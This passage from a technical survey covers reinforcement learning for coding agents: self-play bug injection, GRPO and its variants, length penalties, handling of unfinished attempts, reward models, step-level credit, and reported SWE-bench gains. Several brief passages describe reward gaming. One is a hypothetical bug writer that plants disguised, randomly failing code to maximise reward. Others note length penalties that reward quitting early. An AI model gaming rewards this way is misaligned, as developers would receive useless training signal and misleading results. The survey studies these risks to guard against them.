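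Wei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8. If two of eight attempts succeed, the solve rate is 0.25 and the reward is $1 - 1.8 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. One success would give a reward of 0.775, but no successes would give -0.8, so aiming for extremely hard bugs is risky. With eight attempts, the best target is a solve rate of about 20%.

Failed repairs provide more tasks. The system leaves the faulty patch in the code and has the model repair the result. These "higher-order bugs", as Wei and colleagues call them, resemble mistakes programmers make while fixing code, whereas many of the original bugs are just missing code. The process stops after one round because further rounds would increasingly duplicate existing bugs.

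Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised this starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained in the same containers with human issues and tests. Both benchmarks use written issues, which the self-play model had never seen in this training, so it had learned more than how to satisfy a visible test. The method still relies on human work, because developers wrote the repositories and the tests that the model weakens.

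Wei and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Training only on injecting bugs made the model worse at fixing issues. Training only on repair, with bugs saved from an earlier self-play run, worked less well than creating new ones throughout. They also compared prompts for injecting bugs. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to change one line, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned the least from repairing these bugs. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes worked best.

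Including the solve rate in the injection reward helped very little. A simpler reward, which gave 1 for any bug that passed the checks and -1 otherwise, performed almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the model too little information about how to make a better bug. Bugs that are too easy or too hard also waste attempts but do little other harm.

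Wei and colleagues don't expect self-play to keep improving a model indefinitely. A capable enough bug writer could add code that fails at random 80% of the time and disguise it so well that no repair is possible. It would then earn close to the maximum average reward while the repair side learned nothing. It could also keep making longer chains of one familiar kind of bug. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, not as behaviour they observed. They recommend using a large variety of real repositories and keeping the bug writer from drifting far from its original instructions.

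## How does a pass or fail at the end of a session change the model?

Every source of tasks in the previous section supplies a problem that the model can attempt many times and a program that scores each attempt. The usual way to use those scores to update the model's weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO samples several attempts at one task, compares their scores, and makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

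### Eight attempts at the page bug

Suppose the model attempts the page-counting bug eight times. In two attempts, it tries an empty search, submits the `max(1, ...)` fix and passes. In the other six, it stops after rounding up and fails. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each attempt's reward gives the attempt's advantage, which is +0.75 for a pass and -0.25 for a failure.

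GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Here $\sigma_R = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so the passes get +1.73 and the failures get -0.58.

Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. Comparing the attempts still does much to separate the tokens that affected the result from those that didn't. Suppose all eight attempts open with the same search command. With the undivided advantages, that command gets two pushes of +0.75 and six of -0.25, which add up to zero. The attempts differ only after the existing tests pass. Two of them then try an empty search, and the update makes this more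 likely, with a total push of +1.5. The other six write `submit`, and the update makes this less likely, with a total push of -1.5, even though nobody has labelled the missing check as the mistake.

In real groups, successful attempts can also share steps that didn't contribute to the success. If both successful attempts happened to list the project's files first, the update makes that habit more likely too, and only results from other tasks can correct it. Golubev and colleagues warn that spreading one advantage over thousands of tokens makes the updates noisy. One response is to reward individual steps, which the next section covers.

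When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0, which is why the model learns nothing from the uniform groups in the previous section. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma_R$ so that they don't divide by zero.)

### Why the model's own tokens are the only ones in the loss

Training aims to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ over the trajectories that the model produces. The probability of a trajectory, $p_\theta(\tau)$, is a long product. Some of its factors are the probabilities of the model's tokens, and the rest are the probabilities of the sandbox's responses. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the direction in which to change the weights is

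$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)\Big].$$

$y_k$ is the $k$-th token that the model wrote, and $h_k$ is everything before it, including the issue and the tool output so far. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the sandbox's terms vanish because they don't depend on the weights $\theta$. When a script prints 3, the model reads the 3 and acts on it, but isn't trained to predict it. Together AI and Liu et al. both leave tool output out of the loss.

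In this form a failed attempt has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing, so each update would only reinforce successes, much as rejection fine-tuning does. Subtracting a baseline $b$ brings the failures in. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the attempt, the average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

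A good baseline makes individual updates less noisy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to provide the baseline. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second network.

The group average depends slightly on each attempt because it includes that attempt's own reward. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for a task the model solves with probability $s$, the expected update from a group of $G$ attempts is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla s$ without division by the standard deviation. With eight attempts, this is seven-eighths of the exact gradient of pass@1, so the expected update has the right direction but is slightly too small.

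The leave-one-out baseline in *Back to Basics* (2024) removes the discrepancy by comparing each attempt with the average of the others. A pass on the page bug gets $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$, and a failure gets $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that these are the undivided advantages multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 8/7. DeepSWE uses leave-one-out, but this probably matters less than the other changes to GRPO, because with a fixed group size it multiplies every advantage by the same number.

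### Limiting how far each update goes

Attempts at repository tasks are slow to generate, so one batch often has to serve several weight updates. After the first of these, the current model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})}.$$

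The top is the probability that the current model gives to token $k$ of attempt $i$. The bottom is the probability that the older model gave it when writing the attempt. GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\hat A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right],$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2.

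At the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. In later updates, a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, and a token from a failed attempt stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes a gradient that corrects it.

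The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Neither DeepSWE nor the agent from Liu and colleagues uses this penalty.

The ratio is only valid if its denominator is the probability with which the model sampled the token. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded their text-generation software, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default, so the ratio no longer described the distribution that the attempts came from. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations. Performance recovered when the team turned this filtering off.

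### Rare tokens that the clip silences

A limit of 1.2 times the old probability restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which reaches the limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Familiar behaviour can therefore become almost certain while unusual behaviour barely grows. The attempts in a group then become nearly identical, which leaves little to compare.

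To fix this, DAPO raises only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let the update reduce the probability of rare tokens to zero.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that the clip removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". These words were rare in the starting model but often came where the reasoning changed direction. Its alternative, CISPO, maximises the following sum over all tokens:

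$$\operatorname{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,k},\, c)\big]\;\hat A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k}).$$

The number $c$ is an upper limit, and $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracket as a fixed weight. Suppose the first update raises the probability of trying an empty search from 0.01 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. With GRPO, that token contributes nothing to further updates from this batch. CISPO continues to raise its probability, with a weight of 1.5 or $c$, whichever is smaller. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses the same method to train later MiniMax models as agents.

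Liu and colleagues also use CISPO, but they ignore any token whose ratio exceeds 2. Only about one token in 100,000 has a ratio that high, though some ratios exceed 500. Ignoring these tokens gave an average of 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and capping their weight at 2 gave 52.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Ratios that large come mostly from stale data and from mismatches between the software that generates tokens and the software that trains the model, which a later section covers.

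### Which tasks and which tokens count most

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task contributes. The table gives the advantages for groups of eight.

| Passes out of 8 | Divided: pass | Divided: fail | Undivided: pass | Undivided: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 | +0.88 | -0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 | +0.75 | -0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 | +0.50 | -0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 | +0.13 | -0.88 |

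*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard tasks gain weight at the expense of the rest. Its corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same criticism and says that nearly decided groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the rarer outcome, where a lone pass gets +2.65. But the absolute values of the advantages, added up over all eight attempts, are still larger for an evenly split task. The total for a task with one pass is 66% of the total for an evenly split task with the division, and 44% without it.

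Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the code-editor company's coding agent, gives another reason not to divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but a small penalty for length leaves four of them with 1.00 and four with 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.005, gives advantages of +1 and -1, the same as if half the attempts had failed, so a trivial difference in length would count as much as fixing the bug.

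In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the undivided version averaged 51.9% on SWE-bench Verified and the divided one 50.2%. They treat gaps below about two points as noise, so the averages are weak evidence that either version is better. However, the divided run became unstable late in training and scored only 42.3% at update 350.

The factor $1/n_i$ in the GRPO objective causes a different distortion. If one failed attempt has 2,000 tokens and another has 20,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the downward push. Among successful attempts, shorter ones get a larger upward push per token. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of by the attempt's length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens, so both weight every token in a batch equally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO's answers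 kept getting longer after its reward had nearly stopped rising, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's.

For coding agents, the evidence on token weighting is stronger than the evidence on the standard deviation. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the average score was 52.6% when every token counted equally and 49.2% when every attempt at a task counted equally. Attempts can last from 5 to 100 turns, so equal weight per attempt reduces the influence of the long ones.

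DAPO also treats overlong answers differently and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results, a method called dynamic sampling. DAPO added its changes one after another while training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The scores are for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Also leave cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 |
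| Also raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Also penalise answers close to the length limit | 41 |
| Also count every token equally | 42 |
| Also use dynamic sampling | 50 |

The gain from each change may depend on the order in which the changes are added. Dynamic sampling also takes more compute for a coding agent than for a maths model, because a maths answer involves no tools or sandbox, while each extra coding attempt is a full working session.

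### The Nebius recipe

Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud company, were among the first to apply DAPO to long coding sessions. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model.

1. **Select the tasks.** They cut the SWE-rebench training set to 7,249 tasks. They removed tasks with vague issues, tasks whose tests need a name the agent would have to guess, and fixes that touch more than seven files or at least 500 lines. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results.
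2. **Fine-tune on the model's own successes.** This is the rejection fine-tuning from the first section. While the model collected its successes, its prompt included a sample session to show the format, but the team left this out for fine-tuning. One pass through the data, about 50 weight updates with sessions of up to 65,000 tokens, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%.
3. **Reinforce at 65,000 tokens.** Each iteration took 300 tasks and made ten attempts at each, with up to 40 turns per attempt. The procedure ran the tests, subtracted a penalty for long sessions, computed the advantages (with the division by $\sigma_R$) and discarded attempts with an advantage of zero. It then made between two and eight weight updates, and the new model began the next iteration.
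4. **Reinforce at 131,000 tokens.** When the score levelled off, the team doubled the limit to 80 turns. They removed tasks that the model had never solved and those on which it had reached a success rate of two-thirds, which left 2,028. Each iteration now used 100 tasks. To keep training stable, they doubled the batch size and lowered the upper clip limit from 1.30 to 1.26.

The two reinforcement stages took more than 100 iterations and brought the score to 39%.

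### Paying for every extra turn

The Nebius penalty starts after 10 turns and grows steadily to 1 at the turn limit. For a session of $T$ turns with a limit of $T_{\max}$,

$$R_{\text{final}} = R - \frac{T - 10}{T_{\max} - 10} \quad \text{when } T \ge 10.$$

| Turns | Stage 1: pass | Stage 1: fail | Stage 2: pass | Stage 2: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | -0.50 | 0.79 | -0.21 |
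| 40 | 0.00 | -1.00 | 0.57 | -0.43 |
| 80 | – | – | 0.00 | -1.00 |

This penalty is so steep that, in the first stage, a correct fix on turn 40 gets the same reward as giving up on turn 10. The second stage penalises the same number of turns much less, which may partly explain why the average session became longer during it. DAPO's own penalty counts tokens instead of turns and begins only near the limit. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480.

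Cursor uses a curve that is steep at first and then flattens:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

The effort $x$ combines the number of turns, tool calls and several kinds of token, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to it, and going from 10 units to 11 adds less than 0.01. The agent should therefore answer easy requests quickly, but can make hundreds of tool calls on a hard one with little extra penalty. Cursor reports that the agent learned to make several tool calls at once.

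Liu and colleagues had much worse results with a length penalty. Their runs reached 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified at update 250, then fell to 20.3% at update 350. When the penalty also counted the model's output tokens, the score fell to 8.4% by update 500. They point out that a length penalty can reward failing early, since an attempt that quits after two turns can score higher than a real attempt that fails after a hundred. The first two columns of the Nebius table show the same incentive. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their final recipe, but Nebius and Cursor both trained successful agents with penalties, so the danger depends on the form of the penalty and the rest of the training setup.

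### Attempts that never finish

Some attempts reach the limit on turns, tokens or time before the agent submits anything. Developers disagree about what the model should learn from them. Suppose that, of the eight attempts at the page bug, two pass, four submit a wrong fix, and two never finish. The undivided advantages depend on the rule:

| Rule for the unfinished attempts | Passes | Wrong fixes | Unfinished |
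|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Reward of 0, but left out of the loss | +0.75 | -0.25 | no update |
| Reward of -1 | +1.00 | 0.00 | -1.00 |

In the last row, the two -1s also pull the average down to 0, so the model gets no push away from the wrong fixes.

DeepSWE leaves an attempt out of the loss ("masks" it) if the agent runs out of context, steps or time before finishing. Together AI argues that an agent can stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and keep editing random files, and that if the tests still pass, training rewards those edits too. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. During training with masking, the agent also wrote less in each step and took more steps.

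Golubev and colleagues found that the overlong attempts in their runs often came from an agent that kept repeating itself. Leaving these attempts out removes the examples that would teach the model to stop looping, so the loops can become more frequent. *SWE-Master* (2026) applied DeepSWE's rule to another coding agent, and the reward declined steadily until training collapsed. With SWE-Master's own reward design, the reward kept growing and the sessions got longer.

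Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small trials and decided against it. Composer 2 also has fewer unfinished attempts, because the agent summarises its progress when its context fills up and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training also favours summaries that preserve what the agent needs.

Liu and colleagues keep unfinished attempts in the loss. Their first recipe gave a reward of 0 to every attempt that ended without a valid submission. Their later run on 7,500 selected tasks still gave 0 to attempts that ran out of turns or context, because the agent had made a real attempt. It gave -1 for a malformed command, an incorrectly worded submission or a single response that hit its own length limit, because these failures gave no evidence of whether the model could fix the bug.

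Only the results from DeepSWE and *SWE-Master* contradict each other directly. Both projects tested the same masking rule, which held off a collapse in one and led to a collapse in the other. This may be because *SWE-Master* began reinforcement learning with a model already trained on example sessions, while DeepSWE used no such warm-up.

The other findings are compatible. Masking unfinished attempts avoids rewarding accidental passes, which worried Together AI, but it also fails to discourage loops, which worried Golubev and colleagues. A reward of 0 for every unfinished attempt addresses both problems, because an accidental pass earns nothing and a loop still counts against the model whenever another attempt succeeds. The drawback, which led DAPO to use masking, is that sound work that ran out of room is discouraged too. That matters less when the limits are generous or the agent can summarise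 and continue. For coding agents, a reward of 0 therefore looks like the better default, although neither Together AI's comparison nor *SWE-Master*'s isolates its effect from that of masking. A team whose unfinished attempts are mostly good work cut short would have more reason to raise the limits than to change the reward.

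## Does feedback finer than pass or fail help?

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. After training, the agent wrote an average of about 29,000 tokens over 114 turns per attempt at a SWE-bench Verified issue. In a training attempt that long, a single pass or fail determines whether all of the tokens become more likely or less likely.

Comparing attempts corrects this only for steps that passing and failing attempts share. Training still makes a useful search less likely if it appears only in a failed attempt, and an unnecessary step more likely if it appears only in a successful one. Working out which steps contributed to the result is called the credit-assignment problem.

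### A second model that grades the session

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that takes the record of an attempt and its patch and predicts whether the patch fixes the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model runs no tests, but it was trained on about 100,000 attempts labelled using tests.

In the main setup, an attempt's reward is SWE-RM's score, plus 1 if the patch passes the tests, or minus 0.5 if the agent never finishes. A pass earns between 1 and 2 and a wrong fix between 0 and 1. Because two wrong fixes can get different rewards, the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails. But SWE-RM gives the whole session a single score, so it doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

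Two reward models can do about equally well at picking a correct attempt from several, which is an obvious test for choosing between them, and still have very different effects in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model that raised an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick among its attempts. When used as the reward in training, the first version produced steady improvement, while the second led to a collapse.

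Picking the best attempt depends only on the top score, whereas training uses all of them. Suppose two of eight attempts at the page bug pass, and two reward models give these invented scores, with no test reward added:

| Attempts | Model A: score | Model A: advantage | Model B: score | Model B: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct fix | 0.95 | +0.65 | 0.95 | +0.47 |
| Second correct fix | 0.85 | +0.55 | 0.20 | -0.28 |
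| Three wrong fixes | 0.10 | -0.20 | 0.60 | +0.12 |
| Three other wrong fixes | 0.10 | -0.20 | 0.30 | -0.18 |

Both models would pick a correct fix, but training with model B would make the other correct fix less likely and three wrong ones more likely. The usual measure of this kind of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. It is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B, which is no better than guessing. The AUCs of Shum and colleagues' two versions differed by 0.095.

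The versions also differed in calibration. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the attempts it scores 0.9 are correct. The first version's calibration error was about a third of the second's. A useful reward model must be accurate as well as calibrated. If 30% of attempts succeed, a model that scores every attempt 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but an agent can't learn anything from its scores. This is a counterexample to Shum and colleagues' argument that a calibrated model gives, on average, the same update as the true results would. The two versions differed in both accuracy and calibration, so the collapse doesn't show which mattered more.

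Adding the finished SWE-RM to the test reward raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.8% to 54.8%. SWE-RM without tests produced faster progress at first but weaker results later. The 3-point gain is 15 issues, with one attempt at each, and a single score on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the comparison run had a rather weak test reward, which used only fail-to-pass tests and so could reward a patch that broke something else.

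Finer feedback may not require a separate reward model. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained compared pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task, using a rubric with criteria such as whether the agent searched the right part of the repository and made plausible edits. The model saw the gold patch while judging but not while attempting the task. The ranking changed a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so every pass still earned more than every failure. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when rewarded on tests alone, and a 32-billion-parameter model reached 35.5% compared with 34.4%. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the gains.

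### Credit for single steps

SWE-MILE measures how much closer each step brings the agent to a solution. It keeps a running progress score,

$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,N_t + 0.2\,\big(p_t - 0.1\,[b_t > 0] - 0.5\,b_t\big),$$

and the credit for a step is the change in $\Phi$. $N_t$ is the share of relevant files that the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has read its contents. $p_t$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, $b_t$ is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail, and the square bracket equals 1 if any of them fail. For the page bug, with one relevant file, the steps that change the score are:

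| Step | $N_t$ | $p_t$ | $b_t$ | $\Phi_t$ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| The agent reads the file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| It makes the division round up | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | +0.13 |
| It adds `max(1, ...)` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.07 |

An agent can't build up credit by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code, because it loses as much for each break as it gains for the repair. Earlier steps also receive a fifth of the credit that later steps earn, reduced by 10% for each turn between them.

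Training adds the credit to the outcome advantage, which is usually larger. When two of eight attempts pass, a failed attempt has a leave-one-out advantage of -0.29, and the credit raises its almost correct edit only to -0.16. SWE-MILE therefore still discourages the good steps of a failed attempt, but less strongly. It also shares a weakness with SWE-RL. The relevant files can come from the gold patch, so a valid repair in another file may earn less, though the low weight on $N_t$ limits this effect.

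Measuring progress requires running the hidden tests during an attempt. Cui and colleagues give each attempt a second sandbox, which repeats the agent's edits and tests them while the agent keeps working. Each attempt had about four of these test runs, at 7.3 seconds each, but they delayed its end by only 2.1 seconds on average.

| Training of the same 9-billion-parameter model | SWE-bench Verified |
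|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| GRPO with pass or fail | 58.2% |
| SWE-TRACE, which adds rubric scores | 60.5% |
| SWE-MILE without any milestone credit | 59.4% |
| SWE-MILE without credit for tests | 60.7% |
| SWE-MILE without credit for finding files | 62.0% |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% |

In SWE-TRACE, a language model writes criteria for each issue and grades the session against them. Cui and colleagues built their own version of SWE-TRACE and gave every method the same tasks and budgets. In the closest comparison, SWE-MILE with and without milestone credit differed by 4.4 points. The full method also needed 82 turns per issue instead of 116, as one would expect if it discouraged useless steps.

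*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's contribution more directly. It restores the sandbox to the moment before a decision, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. If the original attempt passed and the alternative failed, the original action gets an advantage of +1. The opposite result gives -1, and equal results give 0. This is done for up to four decisions per attempt, favouring edits and moments when the model was uncertain. Each comparison relies on a single alternative session, so an action can get credit or blame because of luck later on.

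With a 14-billion-parameter model, replay raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 36.4% to 41.7%, but it took 321 GPU-hours instead of 188. Li and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary training for as long as replay on the same hardware, and it reached only 36.7%.

### Another try with the test log

The agents described so far never read the output of the hidden tests. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows its agent some of this output when a patch fails. It resets the repository and starts a second attempt, with the failed patch and an excerpt from the test log in the prompt. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a successful second attempt doesn't change the reward for the first. The update then compares all the attempts at the task with one another.

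Suppose two of eight attempts at the page bug pass and three of the six retries succeed, for five passes in 14 attempts. Before any scaling, a failed first attempt now gets -0.38 instead of -0.29, partly because it is compared with attempts that had the test log. Retries can also help when all eight first attempts fail. The model would otherwise learn nothing from that group, but one successful retry is enough to create a contrast.

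Liufu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two | Failures repaired on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| FC-SWE, but retries start without the patch and log | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

In the last two columns, the agent sees the benchmark's own test output before its second attempt, so those scores are not comparable with ordinary benchmark results. Only the first column measures the agent without that help. In that column, about half of FC-SWE's lead over GRPO remains when the retries contain no information about the failure. Extra practice on tasks the model had just failed may explain the half that remains.

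The experiment shows that models need to learn how to use a failure report. The GRPO model repaired 18.6% of its failures when it started again, but only 15.7% when it received the failed patch and log. The untrained model also did better without them. After FC-SWE training, the model repaired 19.0% of failures with the patch and log and 17.0% without them. This matches what Gehring and colleagues found with contest problems.

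### The case for pass or fail alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome reward looks inadequate mainly because developers sample too few attempts at each task. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, using groups of 32 attempts instead of eight raises the chance that a group contains both passes and failures from 34% to 81%. They argue that finer rewards compensate for small groups but introduce errors, because partial progress can lead in the wrong direction.

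Their main experiments use AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps. With groups of 32, their 14-billion-parameter model completed 79.5% of the tasks in one test set. Rewarding the share of tests passed, instead of requiring all of them to pass, lowered this to 77.7%. Reducing the groups to eight lowered it to 63.1%.

The second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the run with small groups made only a quarter as many attempts. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and call an equal-compute comparison the most important missing check. Their formula doesn't settle the matter either, because 32 attempts at one hard task have an 81% chance of producing a mixed group, while 32 attempts spread over four equally hard tasks produce 1.3 mixed groups on average.

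The first comparison had one training run per reward, and Pu and colleagues treat the small difference as suggestive. The result is still evidence against the idea that partial credit is necessary. But the share of tests passed is one number for a whole session, so the result provides little evidence about step-by-step credit like SWE-MILE's.

Pu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on repository tasks, using groups of 16 attempts and almost pure outcome reward, with a score of -0.2 for attempts that produced no usable patch. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Outcome reward can clearly produce large gains, but they didn't train a version with finer feedback, so the result doesn't rule out that such feedback would have helped.

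### How good were the baselines?

In Pu and colleagues' early AppWorld runs, server faults silently corrupted sessions, and scores levelled off near 47%. Comparable training reached 73% to 74% once the server was stable. That difference is much larger than any gain from finer feedback in this section, so it is important to know how well the comparison run worked.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on just 160 tasks, each of which it could already solve at least once in four attempts, so a sound method should learn nearly all of them. Two public training recipes reached a success rate of about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was faulty credit assignment. The software that reads the model's commands often repairs malformed ones, so if the session goes on to pass, training reinforces the malformed command. After Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding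 sessions with malformed commands and corrected several faults in the training system, the success rate reached 95.8% without giving credit for individual steps.

Penalising format errors is one kind of finer feedback that hardly anyone disputes. Cui and colleagues penalise malformed steps in both SWE-MILE and their GRPO baseline, and Liufu and colleagues do the same in both of their methods. When Liufu and colleagues removed the penalty from one variant of FC-SWE, its training success rate fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three updates.

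For the other kinds, the comparisons with test reward alone differ in how much extra computing they allowed:

| Method | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 3.0 points | Training and running the reward model |
| Wu and colleagues' self-ranking | 1.1 to 2.6 points | Comparing the failed attempts |
| SWE-MILE | 4.4 points | More test runs, mostly on idle processors |
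| FC-SWE, first attempt | 2.8 points | Up to twice as many training attempts |
| Counterfactual replay | 5.0 points | None, since both runs had equal time |

Only counterfactual replay passes the equal-compute test, though SWE-MILE nearly does. Neither had a baseline that was shown to be strong. In the replay experiment, the longer run with outcome reward gained just 0.3 points from the extra time. That could reflect a real limit of outcome reward or the kind of stalled training that Liu and colleagues fixed.

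Liu and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. They started from the same 4-billion-parameter model as FC-SWE, also trained on R2E-Gym, and gained 14.6 points with outcome reward alone. FC-SWE gained 13.8 points and its baseline 11.0. With SWE-MILE's 9-billion-parameter model, they gained 9.5 points, compared with 10.2 for SWE-MILE and 4.6 for its GRPO baseline. The harnesses and context limits differed, and Liu and colleagues had more training tasks in the second comparison, so these figures don't establish which method is better. They do show that better engineering can produce gains as large as those from finer feedback.

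The two kinds of gain might add up. SWE-MILE's credit would be the natural one to try adding to a recipe like Liu and colleagues', because it comes from real test results and takes little time.

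## How much better do trained agents repair real bugs?

In projects where the model had no stronger model to copy, reinforcement learning raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved in one attempt by about 10 to 19 percentage points. The table below includes only models that the same team tested before and after training. The last row comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The row shows the gain from reinforcement learning after Xiaomi had trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate sessions from its larger models.

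| Project and training | Starting model | Harness | Attempts per issue | Stronger teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, fine-tuning on the model's own successes | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-agent style | 10 | No | 11.4% | 20.5% |
| Golubev and colleagues, reinforcement | The fine-tuned model | SWE-agent style | 10 | No | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Together AI, DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 16 | No | 23.0% | 42.2% |
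| Liu and colleagues, unchanged R2E-Gym tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus | 4 | No | 47.4% | 62.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, curated tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus | 4 | No | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, curated tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus | 4 | No | 56.2% | 65.7% |
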